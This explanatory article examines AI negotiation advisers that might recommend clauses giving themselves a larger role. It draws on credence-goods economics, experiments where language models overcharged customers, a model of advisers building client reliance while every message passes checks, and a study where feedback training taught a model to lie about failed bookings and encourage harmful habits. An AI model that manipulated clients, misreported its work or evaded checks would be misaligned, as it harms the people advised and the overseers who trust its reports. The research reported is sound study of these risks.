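# When AI negotiation advisers recommend a larger role for themselves

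## What counts as an adviser recommending a larger role for itself?

Parties that cannot settle a dispute alone often bring in outside help. A mediator is a third party that helps them reach an agreement but cannot impose one. An adviser is a person or system that recommends what a party should do and leaves the decision to that party. A delegate is a system that negotiates for a party without needing approval for each step. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of the work of all three. Parties have long worried that human experts may recommend terms that keep them needing help, and the same worry applies to AI systems. For example, an AI system asked how to end a dispute might propose a standing AI monitor or a yearly review run by an AI system.

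Models serve most often as advisers, because an ordinary chatbot already works that way. It produces a suggestion, and the user accepts, edits or discards it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) draws that parallel and compares the delegate to "agent" products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini Agent Mode, which act for the user without asking at every step. AI has been slower to take on the mediator's role. According to *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, most current tools assist a human mediator by suggesting questions about the parties' underlying interests, drafting offers and predicting whether the other side will accept.

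### Two current cases

On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, told journalists that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported a two-step procedure in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). The user first loads data into a model and asks what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, then asks how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully and with better arguments. Dmitriev said that Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough", but that nobody should rely on a model alone and a person must always check its work.

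The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною*, took the remark to be about the peace talks with Ukraine, while ПРАЙМ wrote only of international negotiations in general. РБК-Україна added that Dmitriev had not named the models he uses. The Russian political news site АПН, in *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), wondered whether he meant a Russian model at all, since he had recently described his conversations about Russia with the American model Grok. Which model he uses matters because its owner would be among those who gain if a draft treaty gave the model a lasting role. None of these reports suggests that a model has written itself into a draft, but they do place an AI adviser close to the text of agreements between states.

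The other case is a proposal, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, in which the research organisation Forethought describes several ways AI could help groups reach agreements. In the simplest, a system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, maps where they agree and disagree, proposes a statement or a next step, and revises it until most of them find it acceptable. Forethought lists "a neutral arbiter with no stake in the final outcome" among the possible benefits. A more ambitious design gives each party an AI delegate. The delegates talk through a neutral mediating system, run by a trusted third party, that receives each side's secrets but doesn't pass them on.

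This section examines the assumption that an AI adviser has no stake in the outcome. For human mediators, having no stake is a rule that a person can break. Under the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), a mediator "should not have a material interest in the outcome". When the same words are applied to a machine, people can easily take them as a description. The Harvard programme, for example, quotes an arbitration firm's view that AI systems "are not influenced by emotions or personal biases". A chatbot has no home country or career, but its owner may earn more the more people use it. Forethought's article also sketches AI arbitrators and AI auditors, which are roles that an agreement could create. It acknowledges that the full version of AI arbitration needs a degree of fairness and neutrality that "isn't attainable today".

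### Three things called bias

When two states dispute a fishery and one accuses the mediator of bias, the accusation could mean three different things.

It could mean side bias, a mediator's preference for one party's terms. For example, the mediator keeps steering the larger share of the catch toward the northern state. This is a fault in a mediator but not in an adviser working for the northern state. Dmitriev openly asks for such favoring in the second step.

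It could also mean a preference for any deal over none. A mediator whose reputation depends on how many cases end in a signed agreement will press the two states to sign, even if their current arrangement serves both better than any deal on offer. The United Nations guidance advises mediators to keep open the option of withdrawing, but that is hard for a mediator who needs an agreement.

It could also mean role interest, which is what an adviser or mediator, or its owner, gains from being used more or for longer, regardless of which party does better. In this case the mediator doesn't favor either party's claim to the fish, but it leans toward terms that keep it in use.

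Professional rules for human mediators already separate impartiality from a mediator's other interests. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution devote one standard to impartiality, meaning freedom from favouritism. A different standard bars mediators from undermining the parties' free choice for reasons such as "higher settlement rates" or "increased fees". Wanting a higher settlement rate creates a pull toward any deal, while wanting higher fees is a role interest. In research on international mediation, *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee, 2013) similarly treats impartiality and interest as separate factors in one model.

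Evidence that an AI mediator treats two states even-handedly does not show whether it has a role interest. The natural way to look for side bias is to compare how the two states fare. A mediator with a strong role interest and no favourite would pass that check, because its unnecessary services burden both states equally.

### The forms a larger role can take

In the fishery dispute, terms that keep an AI system in use could look like this:

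- More issues. The states asked for help with the cod quota. The system suggests that the talks should also take in herring, port access and the rules for search and rescue.
- Longer service. A quota that the states could fix once becomes a quota that somebody must recalculate every year.
- Monitoring or enforcement duties. The system follows the satellite tracks of fishing boats and reports breaches. Forethought's AI auditor, which two organisations would hire jointly to inspect one side's confidential data and report on agreed questions, is a worked-out version of such a post.
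- Power to decide. A clause sends every later disagreement to an AI adjudicator. Forethought imagines this as a standard clause that parties could add to any contract, with human appeal available but "rarely needed".
- Leaving out options that need no adviser. The states receive three well-argued proposals, and the plain fixed quota that they could have administered themselves isn't among them.

Omissions are harder to catch than additions. An extra issue, a longer term, a monitoring post or a power to decide appears in the draft, where a negotiator can strike it out. Dmitriev's rule that a person must always check would help with these, but much less with an omission, because the person checking has to think of the missing option unprompted.

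An AI system can also gain a larger role without proposing it. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School recounts a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it answered $275,000. Sankary kept the number secret and asked both sides whether they would accept it, unseen, if they stayed deadlocked. They agreed. This gave ChatGPT, which had only been advising the mediator, a conditional power to decide the case, and the idea was entirely Sankary's. The parties then went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000, apparently because neither wanted to leave the decision to ChatGPT. So the growth of an AI system's role doesn't prove that the system is biased toward expanding it, and that growth can even help the parties.

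Most serious agreements also have such posts to fill. The United Nations guidance recommends that a peace agreement set out how the parties will implement it, monitor it and resolve disputes under it, but leans against giving that work to the mediator. It says that mediation during implementation usually falls to "another set of actors", so that the parties do not reopen the agreement, and that too much dependence on outside help can undermine a country's ownership of its own peace. The American standards allow a mediator to take on a further role in the same dispute, but only after explaining the implications and getting the parties' consent. Neither text treats a mediator's proposal to continue serving as improper in itself.

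### A worked example

Suppose the two states have three options. Option A is a fixed quota, which is worth 100 to the states together and gives the adviser no further role. Option B is a human commission that meets once a year. It is worth 104 because it can adjust the quota as fish stocks change, and it gives the adviser a small role, say one report a year, which counts as 1. Option C is a standing allocation that the adviser's own system runs. It is worth 98 to the states and gives the adviser a larger role, which counts as 10.

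Let *w* be the weight the adviser puts on its role, meaning the amount of joint value it would give up for one more unit of role. The adviser then ranks options by joint value + *w* × role.

| Option | Joint value | Role | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed quota | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B: yearly human commission | 104 | 1 | 104.5 | 105 |
| C: standing AI-run allocation | 98 | 10 | 103 | 108 |

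An adviser with *w* = 0 recommends B, the best option for the states. An adviser switches to C when 98 + 10*w* is greater than 104 + *w*, which happens once *w* exceeds 2/3. The states then lose 6 points of joint value.

The threshold is the joint value lost by choosing C, divided by the extra role that C gives the adviser. If C were worth 103 instead of 98, the loss would be 1 and the threshold would drop to 1/9. A slight role interest therefore changes the recommendation only in close calls, and the loss from any single choice is small. An adviser with *w* = 0.1 picks C over B only if the states lose less than 0.9 by it. But a long agreement contains many close calls, and the adviser would favor a larger role for itself in each.

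An adviser can also steer the states to C by omission. Suppose C is worth 102, more than the fixed quota but less than the commission. If the adviser leaves B off the list, it doesn't have to argue for C. The states compare 100 with 102 and choose C, which is the correct choice among the options they were shown.

Now let C be worth 110. An adviser with no interest in its role recommends C, since 110 is more than 104, and so do advisers with *w* = 1 and *w* = 5. All three could give the same honest reasons, so the states cannot infer an adviser's motive from its recommendation. Advice to hand more of the work to the AI would also have been good in a study by Zhu and colleagues, in which 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. The groups' joint gains rose significantly only in the games that offered an AI delegate, although more players preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate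 (19%).

### The definition

A recommendation is self-serving if it would change once the adviser, or those it favours, no longer gained from it. This can be tested in the table by setting every figure in the role column to zero and ranking the options again. When C is worth 98, an adviser with *w* = 1 moves from C to B, so its advice was self-serving. When C is worth 110, the same adviser stays with C, so its advice was not self-serving, however much it stood to gain. An adviser with *w* = 0.5 and the original numbers also has an interest in a larger role, but it recommends B with or without the gain. Each recommendation therefore has to be tested separately, because an adviser can have such an interest without its advice being self-serving.

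The words "or those it favours" cover cases where the gain goes to someone other than the adviser. The company that sells the system may gain, or other AI systems may, if a model rates AI solutions above equally good human ones.

To test whether an adviser's gain affects its recommendation, the comparison has to change only who profits. For option C, we can imagine that a public body runs the same allocation system, with the same performance, without a fee. If a human board replaced the system instead, cost, speed and accuracy would probably change too, so a different recommendation would not show that the gain was responsible. Paired tests apply this idea by comparing a model's answers to prompts that differ only in who would gain.

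The definition also distinguishes ordinary mistakes from self-serving ones. Suppose the adviser misreads the data on fish stocks and values C at 106 when it is worth 98. The advice is wrong but not self-serving if the adviser would have made the same error about a system from which it gained nothing. If it would not have made the error when someone else stood to profit, the advice is self-serving, even if the adviser sincerely believed the figure.

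None of this requires a claim about what the adviser intends, which is useful because people disagree about whether a language model intends anything. The weight *w* describes a pattern in recommendations, which could come from an owner's instructions or from a training process that nobody designed to produce it. Human professions have long identified conflicts of interest without having to prove that anyone meant to profit. Under the Model Standards, a mediator has a conflict of interest when involvement with the subject of the dispute, or a relationship with a participant, "reasonably raises a question" about impartiality. The two states are 6 points worse off whether or not the adviser was deliberately seeking the larger role. Intent would begin to matter if the system could tell when somebody was checking, since an adviser that was deliberately seeking the role would then have a reason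 to recommend the commission for as long as the check lasted.

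## Why might an AI adviser gain from being relied on more?

Human experts offer a well-studied comparison for where the weight *w* in the worked example might come from. A mechanic who inspects an engine usually also sells the repair. The driver has to take the mechanic's word that the engine needs replacing, and even when the car runs again, can't tell whether a cheap adjustment would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the category to the standard classification of goods in 1973, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought the many models of credence goods into one framework.

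In that framework, a customer has either a minor problem or a major one. A cheap treatment fixes only a minor problem, while an expensive one fixes either. The customer is dissatisfied only after undertreatment, when a major problem gets the cheap treatment and remains unsolved. Overtreatment, the expensive treatment for a minor problem, looks to the customer exactly like good service. In the fishery dispute, an AI-run allocation would be overtreatment if a fixed quota would have held. The two states would see a working agreement either way.

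### When experts oversell

How an expert cheats depends on what the customer can check. Suppose a driver pays only if the car runs, but cannot see what the mechanic did. A dishonest mechanic will overcharge by making the cheap repair and billing for a new engine, because actually fitting the engine would only add to the mechanic's costs. If the driver can inspect the work, a condition economists call verifiability, the mechanic can no longer bill for an engine that was never fitted. But the mechanic can still profit by fitting an unnecessary one, if that earns more than the cheap repair. This is called overtreatment, and it becomes the main worry when the customer can verify the service.

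States that pay for a standing AI monitor can confirm from its monthly reports that they are getting the service, but not that they needed it. Liability, a rule that obliges the expert to solve the problem, doesn't solve this. It prevents undertreatment (too little service to solve the problem) but not overtreatment (more service than the problem requires).

Prices can remove an expert's temptation to misdiagnose. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one costs 6. At prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to misdiagnose. At prices of 3 and 8, the expensive treatment earns 2, so a selfish expert recommends it to everybody. If half the customers have only the minor problem, that half gets a treatment that costs 4 more than the one they need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that equal profit margins arise without a regulator if customers are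 alike, can verify which treatment they received, and must buy from whoever made the diagnosis. Customers infer from the prices which treatment each expert is tempted to recommend, and experts with unequal margins lose customers.

The proof assumes that customers know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call a very strong assumption. It is also difficult to make an AI provider indifferent between recommending a larger role for itself and a smaller one. A provider that tells two states to adopt a fixed quota earns its margin on a few conversations, while running their allocation for ten years would earn it ten years of margins. The states would have to pay it as much profit for recommending the quota as for the decade of service.

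Separating diagnosis from treatment avoids that problem, which is the reasoning behind having doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacies sell them. Bester and Dahm (2014), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, show that hiring separate experts for diagnosis and treatment can always restore the best outcome in their model, even though payment can depend only on the customer's opinion of the result. A field experiment by Lu, which Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) describe in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, also supports separation. Lu told some doctors that the patient would buy the prescribed drugs from them, and others that the patient would buy elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share of the sales wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while the other doctors' prescriptions showed no such difference.

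### How often human experts do it

In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) sent undercover customers to 61 computer repair shops, about a quarter of those in Austria. Each customer brought a computer with one faulty memory module. The fault produced an error message that any professional should recognise, so incompetence could not explain a large bill. Some customers asked only for a bill, and others said they needed one for their insurance. The average price was 70 euros when customers didn't mention insurance and 129 euros when they did.

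About a third of the increase came from unnecessary repairs, which happened only when the shop thought an insurer would pay. The rest came from inflated working hours. When Kerschbamer and colleagues surveyed repair shops about the result, the shops mostly attributed it to insured customers caring less about the cost. Parties to a peace agreement can be in a similar position, because outside governments often pay for the monitoring.

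A study of dentists is more relevant to advice, because it measured what experts recommended. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment. Dentists with shorter waiting times did so more often, as one would expect if extra work is more valuable to dentists with free appointments. A financial interest makes overselling more common among human experts, but most of these dentists gave honest advice even though they stood to gain from recommending treatment.

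### Language models in the expert's place

Two recent studies put language models into a laboratory version of this market. Four experts set prices, and four customers each choose an expert or stay out and collect 1.6. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and the treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, as in the example above. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), the expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With no objective in its instructions, the model often planned to cheat, while only 15 to 20% of human experts in the same game overcharged. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In single-round games without liability or verifiability, the model without a stated objective always chose the cheap treatment and the high price.

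These results show that models will exploit a customer's ignorance, but not that they prefer to sell larger services. The models mostly undertreated and overcharged, which is the most profitable way to cheat in that version of the game. The instructions also told each model to pretend to be a participant and find a strategy, with payoffs attached to its choices. A chatbot that helps to draft a fishery agreement has no such payoffs, so any incentive to recommend a larger role for itself would have to come from something else.

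### Where an AI system's interest could come from

The most obvious possible reason is that greater reliance could bring the adviser's owner more revenue. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles companies' official statements, up to May 2026, about advertising and shopping in their assistants.

| Assistant | Commercial arrangement |
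|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer for some users on the Free and Go plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen on the basis of the whole conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries within the overview |
| Meta AI | Product search; conversations may shape the ads a user sees on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the assistant; advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
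| Claude | No ads |

OpenAI sells ads by the view and by the click, so more conversations give it more chances to show them. Subscriptions bring in money for as long as users renew. Developers who build products on a model usually pay by the amount of text it processes. Each of these gives a model's owner a reason to want people to use it more.

The model that drafts a clause on cod receives none of the money. Its owner's interest would affect the advice only if the owner passed it on, either through instructions or by training and selecting models for how much people use them. The second could happen unintentionally, if the company keeps whichever version brings users back. OpenAI says that its ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and a later section covers tests of sponsored answers. But a treaty clause that gives the adviser a larger role would be closer to what Qiu and Mei call platform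 self-preferencing, in which a company's system favours the company's own products and nobody outside pays for it.

The strength of the commercial motive also depends on how much the vendor stands to earn. One fishery agreement would add almost nothing to the revenue of a company whose chatbot serves the general public, but it could be a year's income for a small firm that sells treaty monitoring. The commercial motive is well documented in general, but its link to an individual clause is therefore plausible mainly for specialised vendors.

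Operator instructions can lead an adviser to recommend a larger role for itself much more directly. An operator is a company that builds a product on a model and writes the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In one sentence, the operator could tell a negotiation adviser to recommend its own monitoring service where suitable. The user would normally not see this instruction.

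The market experiments give good evidence that a sentence like this would work. When Erlei and Meub told GPT-5.1 that its only objective was to maximise the total payoff of both sides, nearly all the cheating stopped. But the exact wording matters. In Erlei's simulations with liability, Claude overcharged 92% of the time under the same instruction, since overcharging moves money between the two sides and leaves the total unchanged. It charged the honest price 98% of the time when told to care only about fairness between the two sides.

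Erlei's experiments with human customers also show why an operator might write a selfish instruction. Without liability or verifiability, four customers together earned 7.4 on average when they faced human experts, and the experts earned 3.2. With a model instructed to maximise the expert's income, the customers earned 3.6 and the experts 5.2. When Erlei let people choose the objective of a model that would act for them as experts, the two most popular choices were self-interest and the total payoff. So an operator could easily install a role interest and might profit from it. Laboratory markets cannot show whether any operator of a negotiation tool has done so.

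### A preference over the conversation

Training on user approval could bias an AI adviser's advice even without any commercial instruction. Companies adjust their models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) builds this into its proposal to treat AI consultants as players in a game, with their own information and preferences. The user's payoff is *u*(*a*, ω) − *c*(τ), where *a* is the actions of all the parties, ω is the facts of the situation, τ is the transcript of the conversation and *c* is the cost of consulting. The AI consultant's payoff is *v*(τ, ω), which depends on the transcript and the facts but not directly on the actions.

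In the model, the AI consultant's payoff is settled when the conversation ends, so it has no stake in what happens later. A human consultant, by contrast, may want a project to succeed because success looks good on a résumé. The user keeps a veto over every action. Immorlica and colleagues argue that an AI system rewarded for seeming helpful at the time may be over-rewarded for sounding convincing or suggesting something new. In their numerical example, a rational user gets no benefit from such a system, even though everything it reports is accurate.

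In the fishery case, this suggests a bias toward elaborate agreements. A fixed quota takes one line to describe, while a yearly commission or an AI-run allocation gives the adviser more to explain and may impress the negotiators more. But this bias would not favor the AI-run allocation over the human commission, so the adviser's recommendation would stay the same if a test changed only who would run the review. Approval training alone therefore explains overly complex treaties better than it explains provisions that keep the adviser in use.

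The model can still include an interest in a larger role for the AI, because the recommendation is part of the transcript and the system's designer can reward transcripts that recommend certain options. In another example, Immorlica and colleagues let the designer subtract a fixed penalty from options that the system should avoid. They intend the penalty for harmful outcomes, but the same arithmetic works for any purpose. The three options from the previous section are worth 100, 104 and 98 to the states. If the designer subtracts 7 from each of the first two, which are not run by AI, the scores become 93, 97 and 98, and the system recommends the AI-run allocation. The states would then get worse advice unless they knew about the penalty and cancelled it by overstating the value of each of the first two options by 7.

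The proposal is a theory, and its assumptions suit an ordinary chatbot that a negotiator consults before a meeting. They fit less well when a system has already run the allocation for a year and has to advise on whether to continue, because that system can observe outcomes and may act without approval of each step. Immorlica and colleagues list greater freedom to act as an extension of their model.

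### Learned associations and goals of its own

Language models learn from large amounts of text, some of which presents AI as the modern and efficient way to run things. A model might therefore suggest an AI monitor because similar texts often do. This would benefit AI systems in general, and not necessarily the model or its owner. It would happen only if praise of AI outweighed the many warnings about AI in the same body of text, and if the resulting preference survived later training. Whether a model will end up favouring AI is therefore not obvious in advance. Tests can reveal such a preference (see a later section), but a positive result would not prove that the text caused it, since approval training could produce a similar one.

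The most speculative possibility is that the system has a goal of its own and might recommend its continued use to help achieve it. The system would need to keep that goal from one conversation to the next, recognise that a clause would extend its use, and judge that this was worth a loss to the parties. Companies also replace their models often, so the model that drafts a ten-year review clause will probably not be the one that carries out the review, and it would have to value the use of its successor. None of the market experiments tests for such a goal, because the researchers set the models' payoffs.

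### What pushes the other way

Some providers lose money on extra use. Under a flat subscription, each additional question uses computing power but brings in no revenue. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point to the same effect in taxi fares, where the fixed part of the fare gives drivers a reason to finish the ride and find another passenger. A provider on a flat fee would lose money by adding more issues to the talks about cod, but it would still gain from a clause that keeps the two states subscribed for ten years. Ads on a subscription plan, as on ChatGPT's Go plan, give the provider back some of its incentive to encourage heavier use.

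Competition could discipline advisers if clients moved to those that recommend less, but the evidence from human markets is mixed. In a laboratory experiment that Kerschbamer and Sutter review, letting customers choose among four sellers raised the share of possible trades that took place from 45% to 73% and lowered prices. But undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, and the total gains stayed about the same. Among the dentists, the number of competitors nearby did not significantly affect overtreatment. In Erlei's markets, competition helped a great deal once customers could see the objective each expert had given its model, because they moved to experts with benevolent objectives. The gains disappeared when the objectives stayed hidden.

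Asking a second adviser is an easy way to create competition, but its benefits are uncertain. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that telling a computer repair shop about another expert's opinion neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely. A second opinion from a well-known chatbot is also weaker because the first adviser can predict it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model an adviser that tries to steer a client's estimate toward a target and knows roughly what the client's own AI assistant will answer. The adviser shifts its recommendation in the opposite direction to offset the assistant's influence. If the client always consults the assistant, the adviser can offset that influence fully and hit its target. The model assumes that the client takes advice at face value, and a more suspicious client would be harder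 to steer.

Reputation has a different weakness because nobody sees how the rejected settlement would have gone. Suppose 100 pairs of states ask for advice. A fixed quota would hold for 90 pairs, and an AI-run allocation would hold for 98. An adviser that always recommends the quota will have ten public failures, while one that always recommends the AI-run allocation will have two. In the second case, 90 pairs will pay for a service they did not need, and none of them can find out. An adviser that cares about its record would therefore recommend the larger role even if it gained nothing else.

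Experience with human experts partly fits this concern. In a study of American garages by Schneider, which Kerschbamer and Sutter also review, an undercover customer posed either as a local looking for a regular mechanic or as somebody about to move away. The garages made about as many unnecessary repairs in both cases. But they charged the prospective regular less for the diagnosis, a fee any customer can see ($37.70 against $59.75).

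Online ratings have done better. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, found that German computer repair shops with good ratings charged less for the same repair, provided that the rating platform considered the reviews reliable. The reviewers wrote mainly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked, so apparently the friendlier shops were also more honest. That link may not hold for chatbots, because companies train them to be friendly whatever they recommend. Useful ratings would also accumulate slowly, because agreements between states are few and varied, and the talks are often confidential.

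Erlei and Meub tested the effect of reputation by letting customers recognise individual AI experts over 16 rounds. For GPT-5.1 without a stated objective, being recognisable reduced undertreatment by about 6 percentage points and overcharging by about 2. But it raised overtreatment by about 22 points for models told to care about fairness and by about 11 for models told to maximise the total payoff. We would expect this pattern if customers punish only the failures they can see. But when customers could verify the treatment, the models told to care about fairness overtreated more if customers could not recognise them.

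## When does it pay an adviser to build up reliance?

Immorlica and colleagues treated each consultation separately, so the AI consultant in their theory has nothing to gain once a conversation ends. But when two states consult an adviser every week for years, its advice today can affect how readily they follow its advice later. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) works out when an adviser that earns approval would give slightly worse advice now to have more influence later.

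The model tracks reliance, the share of a client's decisions that follow the adviser's advice. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, and nobody took any decisions away from the driver.

### How reliance grows

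In each round, a client with reliance *e* follows the advice with probability *e* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes:

*e*(next) = (1 − *d*)*e* + *h*(1 − *e*)

Here *d* is the share of reliance that fades each round, and *h* is how strongly the adviser's message builds dependence. The factor 1 − *e* is the room left for growth, so the same message adds less when reliance is already high. For example, if *e* is 20%, *d* is 0.05 and *h* is 0.1, reliance rises to 27%.

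The adviser can send two kinds of message. A plain answer is as helpful as possible and builds no dependence. A dependence-building message is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful, and it lowers the adviser's approval by *c* that round. In the fishery talks, a plain answer might give the quota together with the calculation, while a dependence-building message might praise the negotiator's judgement and leave the calculation out.

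Approval also rises with reliance, at a rate *a*. Oberman reasons that a client who already defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher. The adviser's reward in a round is therefore the approval for the message itself plus *a* × *e*. Approval one round ahead is worth *g* times as much as approval now, approval two rounds ahead *g*² times as much, and so on. A discount factor *g* close to 1 describes a patient adviser.

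This makes a dependence-building message an investment. It costs *c* once and raises approval in the rounds that follow. For a client who starts with no reliance, it pays only if *g* is above the patience threshold:

*g*∗ = *c* / (*ah* + *c*(1 − *d*))

The return shrinks as reliance grows, because there is less room left. The investment stops paying when reliance reaches

1 − *c*(1 − *g*(1 − *d*)) / (*ahg*)

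This level is exact when reliance doesn't fade. When it does fade, the adviser stopped somewhat earlier in every case that Oberman computed.

### A worked example

Oberman sets *a* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *h* = 0.01 and *d* = 0. The first dependence-building message raises reliance from 0 to 1%, which adds 0.01 of approval to every later round. With *g* = 0.9, all later rounds together count as much as 9 current rounds, so the message adds 0.09 but loses 0.1. With *g* = 0.95, they count as much as 19 current rounds, so it adds 0.19 for the same loss. The threshold is at *g* of about 0.909.

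At *g* = 0.95, the adviser keeps sending dependence-building messages until reliance reaches about 47%, when it would gain only as much from one more as it would lose by sending it. Starting from zero reliance, this takes 64 such messages in a row. The adviser gives plain answers from then on, so somebody who first tested it in round 65 would find nothing wrong with its messages, even though the client would already be following almost half of its advice.

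The outcome depends heavily on the inputs. The same formulas give these results when one number changes:

| Change to the example | Patience threshold | Result at *g* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | Pays until reliance reaches 47% |
| Messages build ten times as much dependence (*h* = 0.1) | 0.5 | Pays until reliance reaches 95% |
| Messages cost twice as much approval (*c* = 0.2) | 0.952 | Never pays |
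| Reliance fades by 5% a round (*d* = 0.05) | 0.952 | Never pays |
| Messages cost no approval (*c* = 0) | 0 | Always pays |
| Approval doesn't rise with reliance (*a* = 0) | 1 | Never pays |

In this example, doubling the cost or adding a little fading is enough to remove the incentive. Oberman's numbers illustrate how the incentive works but don't predict how much reliance a real adviser would build.

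Oberman links the adviser's patience, *g*, to how much the adviser remembers and how long the relationship lasts. But a long relationship creates an incentive to build up reliance only if training, or the owner's choice between versions of the model, rewards the adviser for later approval. If training scores each reply separately, a reply gets no credit for how the next one is rated.

### Why every message can pass a check

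Suppose a safety team approves an adviser after checking that no single message can shift the client's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message will pass, because Oberman proves that no message can exceed that limit. For example, a client who follows 1% of the advice acts as planned the other 99% of the time, so a message can shift the client's behaviour by at most one percentage point. The limit holds in the first round, when reliance is zero, and it still holds in round 65, when a message can redirect 47% of the client's decisions.

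A stricter, fixed limit also misses messages that build reliance without changing any decision. For example, the adviser might tell the northern state's negotiator that the plan to keep the cod quota is excellent, recommend going ahead, and offer to look over the next plan too. The negotiator does what they were already going to do, so a check for changed behaviour finds nothing.

The proof covers only checks that measure how much a message changes behaviour. A reviewer who looked for flattery or missing calculations would be estimating something closer to *h*, and the proof does not rule out that this could work.

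### What caps and resets do

Oberman measures the client's loss by what the client can still be sure of getting, however the adviser behaves. In the worked example, the client values a hard task and would always choose it when deciding alone, but the adviser recommends an easier one. At 47% reliance, the client can be sure of only 53% of the original value. The measure counts this as a loss even if the adviser is benevolent and always recommends the client's own choice. In that case the client has lost nothing so far, but could not resist if the advice changed, for example because the owner replaced the model.

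A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversations. It limits the client's loss relative to this guarantee to at most the cap divided by (1 − *g*)². If each round is worth at most 1, all rounds together are worth at most 20 at *g* = 0.95. A 2% cap then limits the loss to 8, but a 5% cap limits it only to 20, which is the most all the rounds could be worth. The general limit is therefore useful only if the cap is very low. In the worked example, a bad decision does no damage in later rounds, so a 5% cap limits the loss to 5% of the value. The adviser would still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

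A memory reset, which returns reliance to its starting level at fixed intervals, removes the incentive to build reliance if the intervals are too short for the gains to exceed the cost. With a reset to zero every 15 rounds, a message in the first round can raise approval in only 14 later rounds, which is worth 0.097 after discounting, less than the message's cost of 0.1. With 16 rounds, the message is worth 0.102, so the adviser gains by sending it. The practical difference is tiny, though, because only the first such message is worth sending in a 16-round session, and reliance reaches 1%. By the same arithmetic, a 30-round session would justify 12 messages and bring reliance to 11%.

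The reset does not limit how much reliance an adviser can build within a session if it has some other reason to do so, such as an operator's instruction. By the last of 15 rounds, reliance could reach 13% at *h* = 0.01 and 96% at *h* = 0.2.

The reset also has a practical problem. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but reliance is partly a habit of the client, and deleting the chat history wouldn't make a negotiator who has stopped checking the figures start again. The wipe would work as it does in the model only if the habit also faded between sessions. Another way to remove the incentive is to never credit the adviser during training with approval from later sessions, though the client could still start each session heavily reliant on the adviser.

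Neither capping reliance nor resetting it undoes steering that has already happened. Oberman proves this with a world that can fall from a good condition into a bad one that nobody can leave. In the fishery example, suppose a state could permanently sign away its own quota system, and the adviser recommended this every round. With reliance capped at 5%, there would be a 92% chance that the state signed within 50 rounds. Resets don't prevent this either, because the adviser gets another chance in each new session in which reliance grows again. A separate problem is that a client who no longer knows how to set a quota does not relearn it when reliance drops.

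### Experiments with training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiments, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. The model was almost entirely well behaved at first. In one of the four settings, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users saw its replies but not the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

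In another setting, users sought support with problems such as drinking or gambling, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging the habit. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. After this training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to spot. So a reviewer who looks for bad content may push an adviser toward subtler methods.

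These results show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they do not test Oberman's threshold. The conversations lasted one or two turns, so any reward for manipulation came almost immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over the short runs. Methods for longer conversations have since appeared. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant to maximise its average rating across a whole conversation, which gives an early message credit for later approval. Without discounting, the later gains from a first message in Oberman's example would make up for its initial loss after ten more rounds.

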